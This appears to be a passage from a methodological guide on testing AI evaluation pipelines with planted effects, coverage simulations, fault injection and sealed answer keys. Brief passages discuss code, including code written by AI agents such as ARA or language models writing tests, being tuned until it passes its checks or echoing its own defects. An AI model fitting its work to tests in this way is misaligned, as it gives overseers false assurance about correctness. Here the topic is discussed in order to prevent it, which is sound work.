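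Checking an interval repeatedly can also reduce its coverage. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models on as few items as possible, addresses the case in which an evaluator keeps updating the interval and stops once it is narrow enough. An interval valid for a fixed number of items may not keep its stated coverage under this rule. Stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero is worse. With a check after each fifth of the data, the false-positive rate for a null effect rises from 5% to about 14%. A simulation reveals this only if it applies the same stopping rule as the real evaluation, so the code under test must include that rule.

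### A significant result that disappeared

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared versions of an AI code-review pipeline by planting a defect in each of eight source files and having each version review every file three times. The planted defects tested the reviewers rather than the statistics, but the analysis shows what a planted-effect test of the statistics is for.

A version with two review passes found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews, and a version with one pass found it in 14. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 reviews as independent, gave a p-value of 0.017. Another two-pass version found 18 defects and an external tool found 9, with a p-value of 0.019. Both differences would normally count as significant.

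But the repeats added little information. Of the 32 combinations of file and version, 21 gave the same result all three times. Kwon therefore reran the analysis with the file as the unit. If two versions are equally good, the difference between them on any one file is equally likely to favor either version. The new test goes through all 256 ways of keeping or reversing these differences and counts how many give a total at least as large as the real one.

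In the comparison of 22 with 14, three files showed no difference and the other five all favoured two passes. The total reaches its observed size only if all five differences have the same sign, which happens in 2 of 32 combinations, so the p-value is 0.0625. In the other comparison, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon published both the old and new values and concluded that the design couldn't show an effect, which doesn't mean there was none. Correcting the original p-values for four comparisons would also have made both results non-significant, since it raises each p-value to 0.068.

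Simulating null data could have exposed the problem before the study. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of finding the defect in each file, independently of the other version, and all three repeats give the same result. Fisher's test on 24 reviews would then give a significant difference in about 21% of comparisons. Because the repeats sometimes differed and all the versions reviewed the same files, the real rate would probably have been lower, but still well above 5%.

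The new analysis errs in the other direction. Kwon calculated that with eight files and no ties, a sign test, which counts only how many files each version does better on, reaches significance only if one version does better on all eight. Its false-positive rate is then 0.8%, not 5%, even though the code is correct. Its power is also low. If one version has a 50% chance of doing better on each file and never does worse, the test detects this 14.5% of the time. More repeats on the same eight files wouldn't help. Reaching 80% power takes 15 files for this effect, and 12 to 25 for others of roughly that size.

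Kwon's scripts also check their own calculations. Before printing any result, the script that corrects for multiple comparisons runs a textbook example, in which p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 should become 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. It also confirms that the correction changes its input. The script that calculates power checks 13 known values. For one of them, Kwon had estimated a false-positive rate of 0.29 by hand, but the code correctly calculated the 0.0078 described above.

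### Would a planted horizon have caught METR's mistake?

METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, summarises each model by its *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempts each one eight times. The analysis then fits a curve to the success rates:

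probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The intended fit chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the code instead subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximised, which favoured flatter curves. A strong model solves most short tasks, and a flatter curve that still fits those successes reaches 50% at a longer task. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR removed it on 3 March 2026, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

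A planted horizon would have revealed this mistake, most easily in a corpus without randomness. The researcher picks an h and a β, calculates each task's success rate from the formula, and gives the code those rates as if they were observed. The intended fit returns the planted h and β exactly, so any difference comes from the penalty. The planted horizon has to be near the long end of the task suite because the penalty had less effect on models of middling ability.

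One simulated set of random successes and failures would probably not have revealed the bias. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, so an error of 20% would have looked like chance. Averaging over 100 simulated sets reduces the random error to around 4%, which makes the bias obvious.

Such a test would not reveal other weaknesses, because the planted data would share the assumptions of the fit. When METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks. The curve treats such failures as nearly impossible, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. Data planted from the same curve would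 almost never contain these failures. Other reasonable curves give horizons up to 35% shorter for recent models.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths researchers estimated without a successful human attempt fall within a factor of four. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise of the same kind to the lengths, refit the curve to 200 such datasets at each noise level, and extrapolated back to no noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A planted corpus can include this problem if its author generates the successes from one set of task lengths and gives the code a different set.

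### What recovering a planted value proves

Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath treat recovering the true values as a minimum requirement. Some statisticians take the harsher view that this test checks nothing. On a single dataset, chance can put a faulty algorithm's estimate close to the true value or a correct algorithm's estimate far from it.

The harsher view is too strong for an evaluation pipeline. With exact counts, chance doesn't affect the result, so a corpus that should give 15 points will immediately expose swapped labels or a lost denominator. The view applies better to Bayesian analyses that approximate their answer by random sampling. These analyses return a distribution of plausible values, the *posterior*, and finding the planted value somewhere inside it is little evidence that the distribution has the right width or shape.

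*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a stronger test, called *simulation-based calibration*. To apply it to an agreement rate, the researcher draws a true rate from the prior, simulates 200 replies with that rate and runs the analysis to get, say, 99 independent draws from the posterior. The researcher then counts how many of those draws are below the true rate, which gives a rank from 0 to 99, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times.

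If the code is correct, every rank is equally likely. In a histogram with 20 bars, each bar should contain about 50 ranks, and each has a 99% chance of containing between about 32 and 68. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. If the ranks pile up at one end, the estimates are biased.

The histogram used in simulation-based calibration catches errors that a coverage check misses. Suppose the true rate lies above the 95% interval 4.5% of the time and below it 0.5% of the time. Coverage is exactly 95%, but the histogram slopes. The rOpenSci tutorial calls a check on intervals less robust than simulation-based calibration but more convenient for large models, because nobody has to inspect a histogram for every quantity. It also says that the histograms may need thousands of simulations.

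Even this test misses code that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, because the true rate and the 99 draws then come from the same distribution and every rank is still equally likely. The researcher can catch this error by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated replies under each draw. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity affects which errors the method can detect.

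Most evaluations report ordinary confidence intervals and have no posterior to rank. Measuring coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, and counting the misses above and below the interval separately gives much of the same information. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage at 100 levels between 80% and 99.5%.

### How much recovery the noise allows

When planted answers include random variation, even perfect code can't recover everything. In the worked example, a researcher might want to know which questions make Model A most likely to give in. Suppose the true agreement rates of the questions vary around 35% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the five wordings of a question are independent draws at that rate. Chance alone then gives the observed rate for a question a standard deviation of about 20 points. The *noise ceiling* is the largest share of the observed variation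 that any method could explain:

noise ceiling = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (observed variance)

Here it is about 35%. A test that required the analysis to explain half of the variation between questions would reject correct code.

Nowak used such a ceiling to judge AllotNet. The part of the model that predicts household outcomes reached 99% of it, leaving almost no room for improvement. The model also ranked the seven planted criteria for allocating aid in the correct order. It was less successful at sorting the synthetic participants into their planted groups, scoring 0.671 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected from random sorting. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because some participants' choices may not show which group they belong to. Nowak notes that some planted structure is provably impossible to recover when it is too faint.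 A useful comparison would be the score of a method that is given each group's preferences and only has to assign the participants.

AllotNet recovered these patterns from 98 million usable choices, but Nowak expects only several thousand comparisons from each stratum of the real sample. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per weight. By that rule, one component of AllotNet, which has 2,353 weights, would need nearly 118,000 observations. Nowak has therefore registered a simpler Bayesian model as the comparison for the real study. A very large synthetic sample is good for finding bugs because there is little noise to obscure them. To learn what the real evaluation can recover, the researcher has to rerun the simulation with the number of items and the clustering expected in the real evaluation.

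## Checking that the test can detect faults

If a pipeline passes every check on a planted corpus, it may be correct, or the checks may be unable to detect its faults. To find out which, the researcher can break the pipeline on purpose and see whether the test fails.

A test can pass without checking anything. If the pipeline crashes halfway through a run but the results file from yesterday's successful run is still in the output folder, a script that compares that file with the answer key will report a pass. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), an account of testing a program that verifies bundles of evidence, lists other ways this can happen, such as a missing file, a search pattern that matches nothing, or an error that the code catches and ignores. It concludes that a check has not been seen to work if it has never been seen to fail.

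Such checks appear in careful studies too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used a script to check that they had frozen the predictions for one experiment before computing any scores. The script inspected an unused directory, so they had to rely on the files' creation times instead. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reports three defects that "passed a control that ran and did not look". Kwon abandoned a hand-scoring method after it counted six claims in four runs whose answers were empty.

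In the worked example, the comparison script should delete old results before each run and print how many replies it compared, which should be 800.

### Injecting faults into the worked example

*Fault injection* means putting a known error into the pipeline to see whether the test reports it. Programmers call a copy of a program with one such error a *mutant*. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) describes mutation analysis as the standard way to find out what a set of tests can detect.

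The researcher starts with a pipeline that passes the test, writes down a fault and the symptom it should cause, adds that fault to a copy of the code, and runs the test again. If swapping the conditions should turn Model A's effect into −15 points but the pipeline prints −11, something else is also wrong. The researcher should add faults one at a time because two can cancel each other out. For example, code that swaps the conditions both when it sends the prompts and when it stores the replies still prints the right table.

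| Fault | Expected symptom | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The code swaps the two conditions | A's effect is −15 points instead of 15 | Effects against the key |
| The code duplicates every row when a run resumes | Rates unchanged; half-width of A's interval falls from 7.9 to 5.6 points | Row count; interval calculated by hand |
| The analysis ignores clustering | Half-width is 7.9 points instead of 13.7 | Interval calculated by hand |
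| The cache returns A's answers for B | B's effect is 15 points instead of 0 | Null cell; log of requests |
| The scorer counts truncated answers as "no" | A's effect is 5 points, with no missing replies listed | Count of missing replies |
| The scorer doesn't recognise curved apostrophes | None | None |

The test can detect most of these faults only because the corpus has a particular feature. Swapping the conditions leaves Model B's effect at zero, so the swap shows up only in Model A's effect. Detecting the clustering fault requires the partly clustered corpus, because the two half-widths are about the same in the scattered one.

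Duplicated rows narrow the interval only if the code treats every row as independent. A cluster-robust interval stays exactly the same, because duplication doubles both the total for each question and the number of rows. In that case, the row-count check is the only one of these that fails.

Testing for the truncation fault requires a copy of the corpus in which some replies break off before they name a city. In this copy, 20 of the 70 replies in which Model A agrees after the opinion is stated are cut off, so that counting them as "no" lowers the agreement rate from 35% to 25%. If the 20 were taken from the non-agreeing replies instead, the rate would stay at 35% and only the count of missing replies would be wrong.

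Some faults have no effect on the scores. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for hardware design, found that its parser accepted answers that had been cut off inside a block of code. The fault affected seven submissions. The next program in the pipeline couldn't read them, so they scored zero. The corrected parser rejects them immediately and they still score zero, so comparing scores could not have revealed the fault.

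### A fault that the corpus misses

The scorer in the last row of the table recognises some agreements by searching for phrases such as "it's Sydney". The templates use straight apostrophes, but some models may print curved ones. If the scorer treats the two characters as different, it will pass the test on the planted corpus but miss agreements in real replies that use curved apostrophes.

The researcher can extend the corpus with a copy that has curved apostrophes in all of Model A's replies after the opinion. If half of the 70 agreeing replies can be identified only by a phrase with an apostrophe, the faulty scorer counts 35 of 200 replies as agreeing, and the measured effect is −2.5 points instead of 15. It's best to change only one cell, because losses in both conditions could partly cancel out in the effect. The same method works for line breaks, bold type, accents and any other feature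 that is the same in all the templates.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* includes a checklist. Several of its items were added only after the defects they would have caught had been found. A planted corpus will grow in much the same way. When someone finds a fault that the corpus missed, the researcher can add a reply that exposes it, then put the fault back into a copy of the code to confirm that the test now fails.

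### What the detection share measures

The *detection share* is the proportion of injected faults that make at least one check fail. In the table it is five out of six, or 83%. A test that compared only the rates and effects with the key would detect three of the six: the swapped conditions, the cache fault and the truncated answers. Once the corpus includes curved apostrophes, the full test detects all six.

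Detecting 100% of the injected faults doesn't mean that the test would detect every fault, because the injected faults include only those somebody thought of. A confidence interval doesn't solve this. Kwon tested a scorer on 12 fabricated claims about code. The scorer rejected all 12, and Kwon gave 75% as the lower 95% confidence limit for its true detection rate. That limit is valid only if the 12 claims are typical of the false claims the scorer will be given. Injected faults are not a random sample of the faults that programmers make, so a similar limit for detecting six out of six would have no clear meaning.

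The share of mutants detected also becomes less informative once it is a target. *GateTruth* required each of its 60 test programs to detect at least 95% of mutants, and its developers changed ten of the programs in response to a mutation result. They acknowledge that their programs and those of an older benchmark are not directly comparable, because the older benchmark's authors never saw this measure.

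Reporting the detection rate separately for each kind of fault makes it more useful. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested methods for finding errors in data collected from scientific papers. It simulated reports on 400 materials and put errors of seven classes into 15% of the records. The detection rate was 100% for unit or scale errors, 96–98% for swapped labels and context errors, and 78% for copied errors. An average over all seven classes would depend on how many errors of each class the researchers injected.

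Real bugs are a good source of faults that the researcher might not think of. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) trained language models to create faults, using a collection of 5,007 bugs that developers had left in Python programs. Each record pairs a correct function with its faulty version. The bugs include wrong parameters, omitted calls, incorrect return values and missing error handlers, all of which can occur in an evaluation pipeline. Published errors in evaluations are even closer to the faults that the test needs to detect. Mirzaei's example, in which a majority vote replaced the model's pick, takes a few lines of code to reproduce.

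Fault injection sometimes exposes errors in the test itself. *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (2026) reports two such errors in its own test code. One caused the first random draws from neighbouring seeds to be correlated. A coverage simulation that numbers its seeds from 1 to 1,000 could have the same problem, which would make its corpora less independent than they seem.

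When a check fails, the researcher should examine the corpus and the key as well as the pipeline. *Between the Commits* (2026) analysed 105 occasions on which an AI wrote code for one project and found 15 errors that the AI corrected before saving the work to the project's history. Eight were in the tests or their synthetic data, four were in the code being tested, and three were failures to update old tests after a correct change.

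### When the corpus and the pipeline share a mistake

Fault injection doesn't reveal a misunderstanding shared by the corpus and the pipeline. Suppose one researcher writes both and assumes that refusals don't count toward the total. In the copy of the corpus with ten refusals, the key and the code both give Model A's effect as 16.8 points instead of 15. The test passes even though the written protocol specifies a share of all 200 items.

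The risk is greater when a language model writes the code and then the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests generated after the code tended to repeat the code's assumptions and miss its defects, especially when the task description was ambiguous. When language models were given faulty code and asked for tests in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), on average only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. A model that writes a planted corpus should therefore work from the protocol, without access to the pipeline.

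A second author who writes the corpus and the key from the protocol alone will have to ask what to do with refusals, hedges and empty replies. The two authors should settle these questions by amending the protocol, because if the second author looks up what the code does instead, the key will repeat any mistake in the code.

In an *independent reimplementation*, another person writes the analysis again from the protocol, and the researcher runs both versions on the same data. This check also works on real replies, which have no answer key. If one version counts refusals and the other drops them, a difference in their results can show that the protocol is unclear about refusals. Two people can still misread the same sentence in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a correct key.

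Shi and colleagues study whether different AI models represent the same inputs in similar ways. One of their measures counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours in one model are also neighbours of its caption in another. They compared their code with the published reference code of two earlier studies, and the results matched to within 0.00000002.

In a further comparison, the few exceptions came from two inputs with identical captions. One published program broke the tie between them differently. Another computed a tiny distance between the captions instead of zero, which changed some scores by up to 0.001. These differences are too small to matter here, but they show that two sensible programs can handle identical captions differently.

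Researchers should set the tolerance for such comparisons in advance. In another experiment, the agreement check failed because of differences smaller than one part in a trillion. Shi and colleagues accepted the result anyway, but they had already seen their decision rule's output.

### Sealing the answer key

Even when different people write the corpus and the pipeline, the pipeline's author may adjust the code until it prints the expected figures. A *sealed answer key* prevents this because nobody who works on the pipeline can read the key until the pipeline's output is final. The corpus author computes a hash of the key and gives the pipeline's author only the hash and the replies. Once the pipeline's author has run the code and sent back the output, the corpus author opens the key, and everyone can check that it still matches the hash, which shows that nobody has edited it.

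A sealed answer key works for only one test. If the pipeline reports 13 points and its author learns that the correct answer is 15, any change that produces 15 will look like the right fix, even if a second fault remains. The next sealed test needs a new corpus with different rates.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* describes ARA, a system that hides the planted values from the AI agents that write its analysis code. But ARA tests each script for up to 12 rounds and repairs it after every failure, so a script could come to fit its test datasets without being correct in general. The study gives no evidence that this happened.

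### Planting violations that should stop the pipeline

Some replies are so incomplete that the pipeline shouldn't report an effect. A *planted violation* is a corpus built to break a condition for a valid result. The pipeline passes if it withholds the result and outputs the correct reason.

Suppose the pipeline in the worked example does not report an effect if the two conditions have lost different numbers of replies. If 20 of Model A's replies are unreadable in the opinion cell and none in the neutral cell, this rule blocks the report, as it should. But the researcher can plant a second corpus in which 20 agreeing replies are unreadable in the opinion cell and 20 non-agreeing replies are unreadable in the neutral cell. Both cells now have 180 readable replies, so the rule allows the report, even though the agreement rates are now 50 of 180 and 40 of 180 and the effect has shrunk from 15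 points to 5.6. A rule that limits the losses within each cell would block this report too.

Sopasakis and Sopasakis (2026), in *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation*, planted a similar violation for a proposed experiment with EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The experiment takes a measurement of brain activity, then randomly chooses the delay before an event. If the measurement reflects only past information, it can't depend on the delay. An apparent dependence may come from a fault, such as signal processing that lets later activity leak into the measurement.

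The plan requires the locked pipeline to behave as declared on seven families of simulated data before anyone analyses real data. Each family contains 1,200 datasets.

| What they planted | Verdict | Datasets with this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No material effect | 1,073 |
| No effect, with several complications in the data | No material effect | 1,185 |
| Effect in the predicted direction | Effect | 1,189 |
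| Effect in the opposite direction | Opposite effect | 1,191 |
| Leak of later signals | Diagnostic failure | 1,200 |
| Selective loss of trials | Selection problem | 1,196 |
| Selective loss that keeps the numbers balanced | Selection problem | 1,199 |

The pipeline did not falsely find the predicted effect in any of the 2,400 datasets without an effect, but its caution meant that it reached no firm conclusion in 127 of the 1,200 simpler ones. It reached firm conclusions more often on the more complicated datasets, mainly because it used a different statistical method for them. A check on the overall loss of trials missed balanced losses, as in the worked example. A separate check on whether the loss depended on the measurement and the delay together detected them in every dataset.

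The size of the planted effects also mattered. When the effect was 60 microvolts per second, neither of the two statistical methods ever declared that there was no material effect. When it was 20, one method did so in about 30% of datasets. Sopasakis and Sopasakis therefore use that method to support claims of no effect only for effects of at least 30 microvolts per second, and the other method only for effects of at least 15. They have not analysed any human data, so these results apply only to the kinds of effects and faults they simulated.

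A pipeline that can withhold a result needs a label for that outcome, separate from pass and fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, marks a prediction as unscoreable if a measurement check fails, and never converts this label into a pass or a fail. Some predictions were unscoreable because a timing check passed for only one of three random seeds.

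In other cases, the pipeline should stop before the first model call. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* describes a run that used six models instead of the two in the locked design. Its safeguards include a rule that aborts the run if the number of models differs from the design, and another that compares the files' hashes with those in the preregistration. The researcher can test rules like these by adding a third model to the worked example and confirming that the pipeline stops before the stub receives a request.

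### What one team did when its checks failed

Shi and colleagues had committed to running six known-answer checks on synthetic data and requiring their code to pass them all before they analysed real data, but the code passed only four.

In one of the failed checks, the code fitted a rising curve to data with a known exponential relationship. The curve had to explain 99.9% of the variation in data left out of the fit, but it explained 99.78%. In the other, an estimate of how many neighbours two models share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by up to 0.057, above the tolerance of 0.02.

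They amended the plan so that the check on the curve used the same data for fitting and testing, and the curve explained essentially all of the variation. This check is easier to pass because a flexible curve usually fits the data it was fitted to better than new data. The amendment also required them to rebuild the synthetic data, which they didn't do, so the pass is based on the original run. They marked every value that came from the original method.

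When estimating shared neighbours, the researchers replaced an approximation with an exact formula if there were three or fewer neighbours. They also considered up to four alternative estimators that they had listed in advance. Each had to beat two simple predictors on synthetic data. None did, so the researchers dropped the preregistered test that depended on the estimator and reported it as unvalidated.

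In three of that contest's four comparisons, one of the simple predictors described exactly or approximately how the synthetic data had been generated, so it was very hard to beat. The failure doesn't show that the theory behind the estimators is wrong.

They also disclose that they broke their own rule by running one comparison on real data before recording the amendment, although this comparison used neither of the failed checks. Dropping the test was a stricter response than relaxing the check on the curve, but they report both decisions, so readers can discount the results that depend on the relaxed check.

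Planted data also showed that one rule couldn't detect a pattern it was meant to identify. In theory, the share of common neighbours could fall, stay flat or rise as the researchers added images. The rule classified none of 87 combinations of real models and settings as rising. But it also classified nine rising synthetic cases as flat, so the lack of rising cases in the real results is only weak evidence that none exist.

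### Do such tests reduce errors?

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) rehearsed each live experiment in simulation, and one rehearsal revealed two problems in the detectors before the live run. Cases like this show that rehearsals can reveal faults, but not how many remain undetected or whether another kind of review would have revealed the same ones.

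The study of ARA comes closest to comparing scripts with and without planted tests. For each of 33 research questions, ARA wrote a study protocol and an analysis script. A second AI agent audited the script, and ARA then tested it on its planted datasets. The baseline was a single script from a language model, with no protocol, audit or testing. The table shows how many of the 33 scripts failed to produce a complete numerical result on the real data, for a precise and a vague version of each question.

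| | Precise question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| ARA, before the audit | 15 | 19 |
| ARA, after the audit | 10 | 13 |
| ARA, after testing on synthetic data | 10 | 12 |

The simpler baseline gave complete results more often and cost about 15 cents per script, compared with $12 to $13 for ARA. Most of ARA's improvement came from the audit, and testing on synthetic data reduced the number of failures by only one.

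A complete result can still be wrong, and some of ARA's results were incomplete because the system had concluded that the data couldn't support a causal estimate. The baseline produced one interval on the wrong side of zero and ARA's final scripts produced none, but a single case is weak evidence. Some of those final scripts had never passed the synthetic tests and were just the last version when the 12 rounds ran out, so these figures can't show whether passing such a test makes a script more likely to be right.

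No controlled study seems to have compared the error rates of evaluation pipelines with and without planted-effect tests. Researchers could run one by asking many programmers to each write a pipeline from the same protocol, giving a planted corpus to a randomly chosen half of them, and then using a second corpus that none of the programmers has seen to count the errors left in every pipeline.

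## What a passed test leaves unproven and what a small live run adds

In the worked example, a pass shows only that the pipeline prints effects of 15 and 0 points, with the intervals the researcher worked out by hand, when given 800 replies of the planted kinds with 40, 70, 24 and 24 agreements in the four cells. More generally, a pass shows that the pipeline recovers effects of the planted kind and size from answers of the planted form.

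A passed test doesn't show that real models have the effect. Model A's 15-point effect was planted, and the real model's effect may be 2 points or −5. The items may also fail to measure the intended behaviour. If the questions are so obscure that a model doesn't know the answers, it may reasonably treat the user's opinion as a hint. The planted corpus would give the same output whether or not the questions had this flaw. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech. The benchmark's estimates can be precise and still miss part of what it is supposed to measure.

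A pass also depends on the assumptions that real answers take the forms the author foresaw and vary as much as the simulated ones. Either assumption can be wrong without causing an error message.

### Synthetic checks that missed a failure on real cells

Xu and colleagues' method passed synthetic checks before it failed on real data, and they published all of those checks. In their main experiment, light activates ERK, a signalling protein, in engineered cells. The hundreds of cells in each microscope field all receive the same random sequence of light pulses. The researchers trained models to predict the cells' ERK activity and used these models to test whether the light had any effect.

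At each moment, the analysis calculates the model's probability for the observed activity given the actual pulses. It does the same for 127 alternative pulse sequences, drawn by the same rule the experiment used to randomise the pulses. If light has no effect, the actual sequence should not predict the activity better on average than the alternatives. The analysis divides the probability under the actual pulses by the average over all 128 sequences, then multiplies these ratios over time.

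The result is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so chance produces a value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Xu and colleagues report its natural logarithm, which is about 3 for an e-value of 20. A negative logarithm means that the model predicted worse with the actual pulses than with the alternatives.

Before analysing the real outcomes, they ran these checks, each of which they had fixed in advance.

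| Check | Result | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experiments | At most 5 false positives in 256 runs of any null setting | Lost power for ordinary effects, because the planted ones were nearly invisible by design |
| Real pulse records with simulated null outcomes | At most 0.4% false positives | Any loss of power, because there were no effects to find |
| Power test | Found every effect at the two larger of three sizes | Problems with many cells, because each field had only one simulated outcome |
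| Rehearsal of the whole pipeline | Log e-value of 136 | Problems with a wrong model, because the data were simple enough for the models to be nearly right |
| Sealed challenge | No false positives in 3,400 null runs | Problems with many cells, because no dataset had many cells sharing one sequence |

The sealed challenge was the most demanding. It came from a separate session after Xu and colleagues had frozen the method, and the method's author never saw the code that generated the data. It contained 11 families of data, including new experimental designs and a known error in the randomisation rule. The method reached the required power of 80% in 15 of the 16 settings where an effect was clearly detectable in principle. Xu and colleagues disclose that the challenge's designer had seen the source code of the prediction models, but this doesn't explain what the challenge missed.

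They then ran the registered analysis on nine real fields. Biologists already know that light drives ERK in these cells, so the fields were a positive control. The log e-value had to reach 4.6 for the method to report an effect, but it was −9576 for predictions ten minutes ahead and −2975 for thirty minutes ahead.

These values aren't evidence that light has no effect. The method added up the log scores of all the cells in a field before comparing the sequences. If a model misjudges the response to light in the same way for every cell, its error is multiplied by the number of cells. Suppose a wrong sequence scores 0.02 better than the actual one in each cell. The difference is negligible for one cell, but over 500 cells it adds up to 10, which makes the wrong sequence look about 22,000 times more likely. In a second dataset, where each line of cells received its own pulses, the same method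 found strong effects at two of three time horizons.

Xu and colleagues located the fault by returning to synthetic data, this time with 500 cells in every field, and the failure appeared immediately. When they tripled the strength of the planted effect, the median log e-value fell from −317 to −1680, so a stronger effect produced worse evidence. With the true equations in the model, the effect was detected in all 16 runs. They then changed the pipeline one step at a time. The effect was detected in all 8 runs before the step that pooled the cells' scores, and in none after it. The earlier checks missed the fault because none of them combined many cells per field with an imperfect model.

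They chose to correct this by dividing the summed score by the design effect, which also widened the intervals for clustered questions in the worked example. With 500 cells and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 50.9, so the 500 cells count as about ten independent cells.

Xu and colleagues had committed to a rule for choosing among this repair and two others. All three found every planted effect and gave no false positives, so the choice depended on a tie-break, the score in the hardest setting. The rule defined that setting as the one with the lowest pooled detection rate, but all the settings tied, and the script used the first on the list. They can't show that they chose this fallback in advance, because they first saved the script together with the result. The chosen repair would have won the tie-break in 9 of the 12 settings, and they conclude that it and the runner-up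 perform about equally well.

A rehearsal on synthetic data also influenced the plan for the next real test. With noise shared by all the cells in a field, the repaired method found the effect in 27 of 32 runs at ten minutes but in only 2 of 32 at thirty. The researchers therefore registered the ten-minute test as the only primary one. They applied the method to a field whose outcomes none of them had seen, and it gave a log e-value of 23.1, an e-value of about 11 billion, against a threshold of 20.

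Real positive controls showed that there was a fault. Synthetic data was enough to find it and choose a repair, and a previously unopened field confirmed that the repair worked. This confirmation is narrow because it covers one field, one time horizon and an effect that biologists already knew about. The same repair later failed on a published model that predicts frames of Atari games. The repaired method found an effect in none of 96 test segments in which the player's actions visibly mattered. Averaging e-values over a fixed range of adjustments, instead of estimating a single adjustment, found the effect in all 96.

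The loss of power also made one of their null tests meaningless. In a simulated world where actions had no effect, they deliberately drew the alternative sequences by the wrong rule and expected false positives. The repaired method gave none in 64 episodes per setting, but only because it could hardly detect anything there. A version with more power reported the false effect in at least 98% of episodes. A null test is therefore informative only if the method can find a planted effect in data with the same structure.

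### Variation that the simulation leaves out

The coverage simulation for the worked example drew new questions and answers in every run, but it always used the same scorer and the same sentence to state the opinion ("I think it's Sydney"). It therefore can't show whether the effect depends on that sentence. The interval formula and the simulated data both leave out this source of variation, so coverage comes out at about 95% even if the interval is too narrow for real answers. The synthetic datasets in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* have the same limit, since they are stress tests of the method and not "calibrated reproductions of empirical variance".

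Suppose Model A's effect varies between opinion sentences with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error for the partly clustered corpus was 7.01 points, so the full standard error is √(7.01² + 4²), or 8.07. The interval widens from 1.3–28.7 points to −0.8–30.8 and includes zero. Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces only the 7.01-point term.

| Questions, in five wordings each | Half-width the pipeline prints | Half-width needed | Real coverage of the printed interval |
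|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13.7 points | 15.8 points | 91% |
| 400 | 4.3 points | 9.0 points | 66% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these matches, each using five versions of the prompt. Messing treated the average across all judges and prompts as the true value and checked how often a standard 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the standard errors that evaluators usually report were 53–70% too small.

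Leaving out the interactions between them, the sources of variation add up like this:

variance of the result = (item variance / number of items) + (prompt variance / number of prompts) + (judge variance / number of judges)

Repeating the same call reduces none of these terms. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for command-line agents, include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

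The largest source of variance depends on the evaluation. For 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% came from the items and 2.7% from the prompts. A researcher therefore can't simply borrow these shares from another study. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the factors likely to vary, such as several prompts with several judges.

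The pilot can also show where extra calls would help. For the safety items, Messing compared larger designs with a baseline of one prompt and one judge. Three prompts and three judges were projected to halve the standard error at nine times the baseline cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times the baseline and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

The wider interval is right only for a claim about prompts and judges in general. It is too wide for a claim about one fixed set of prompts and judges, and in Messing's simulations it contained the true value 99–100% of the time. Once the researcher has decided which claim to make and estimated the missing variance, they should add that variance to the coverage simulation. In the worked example, each simulated corpus would get its own random shift with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the old interval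 should then fail the coverage check.

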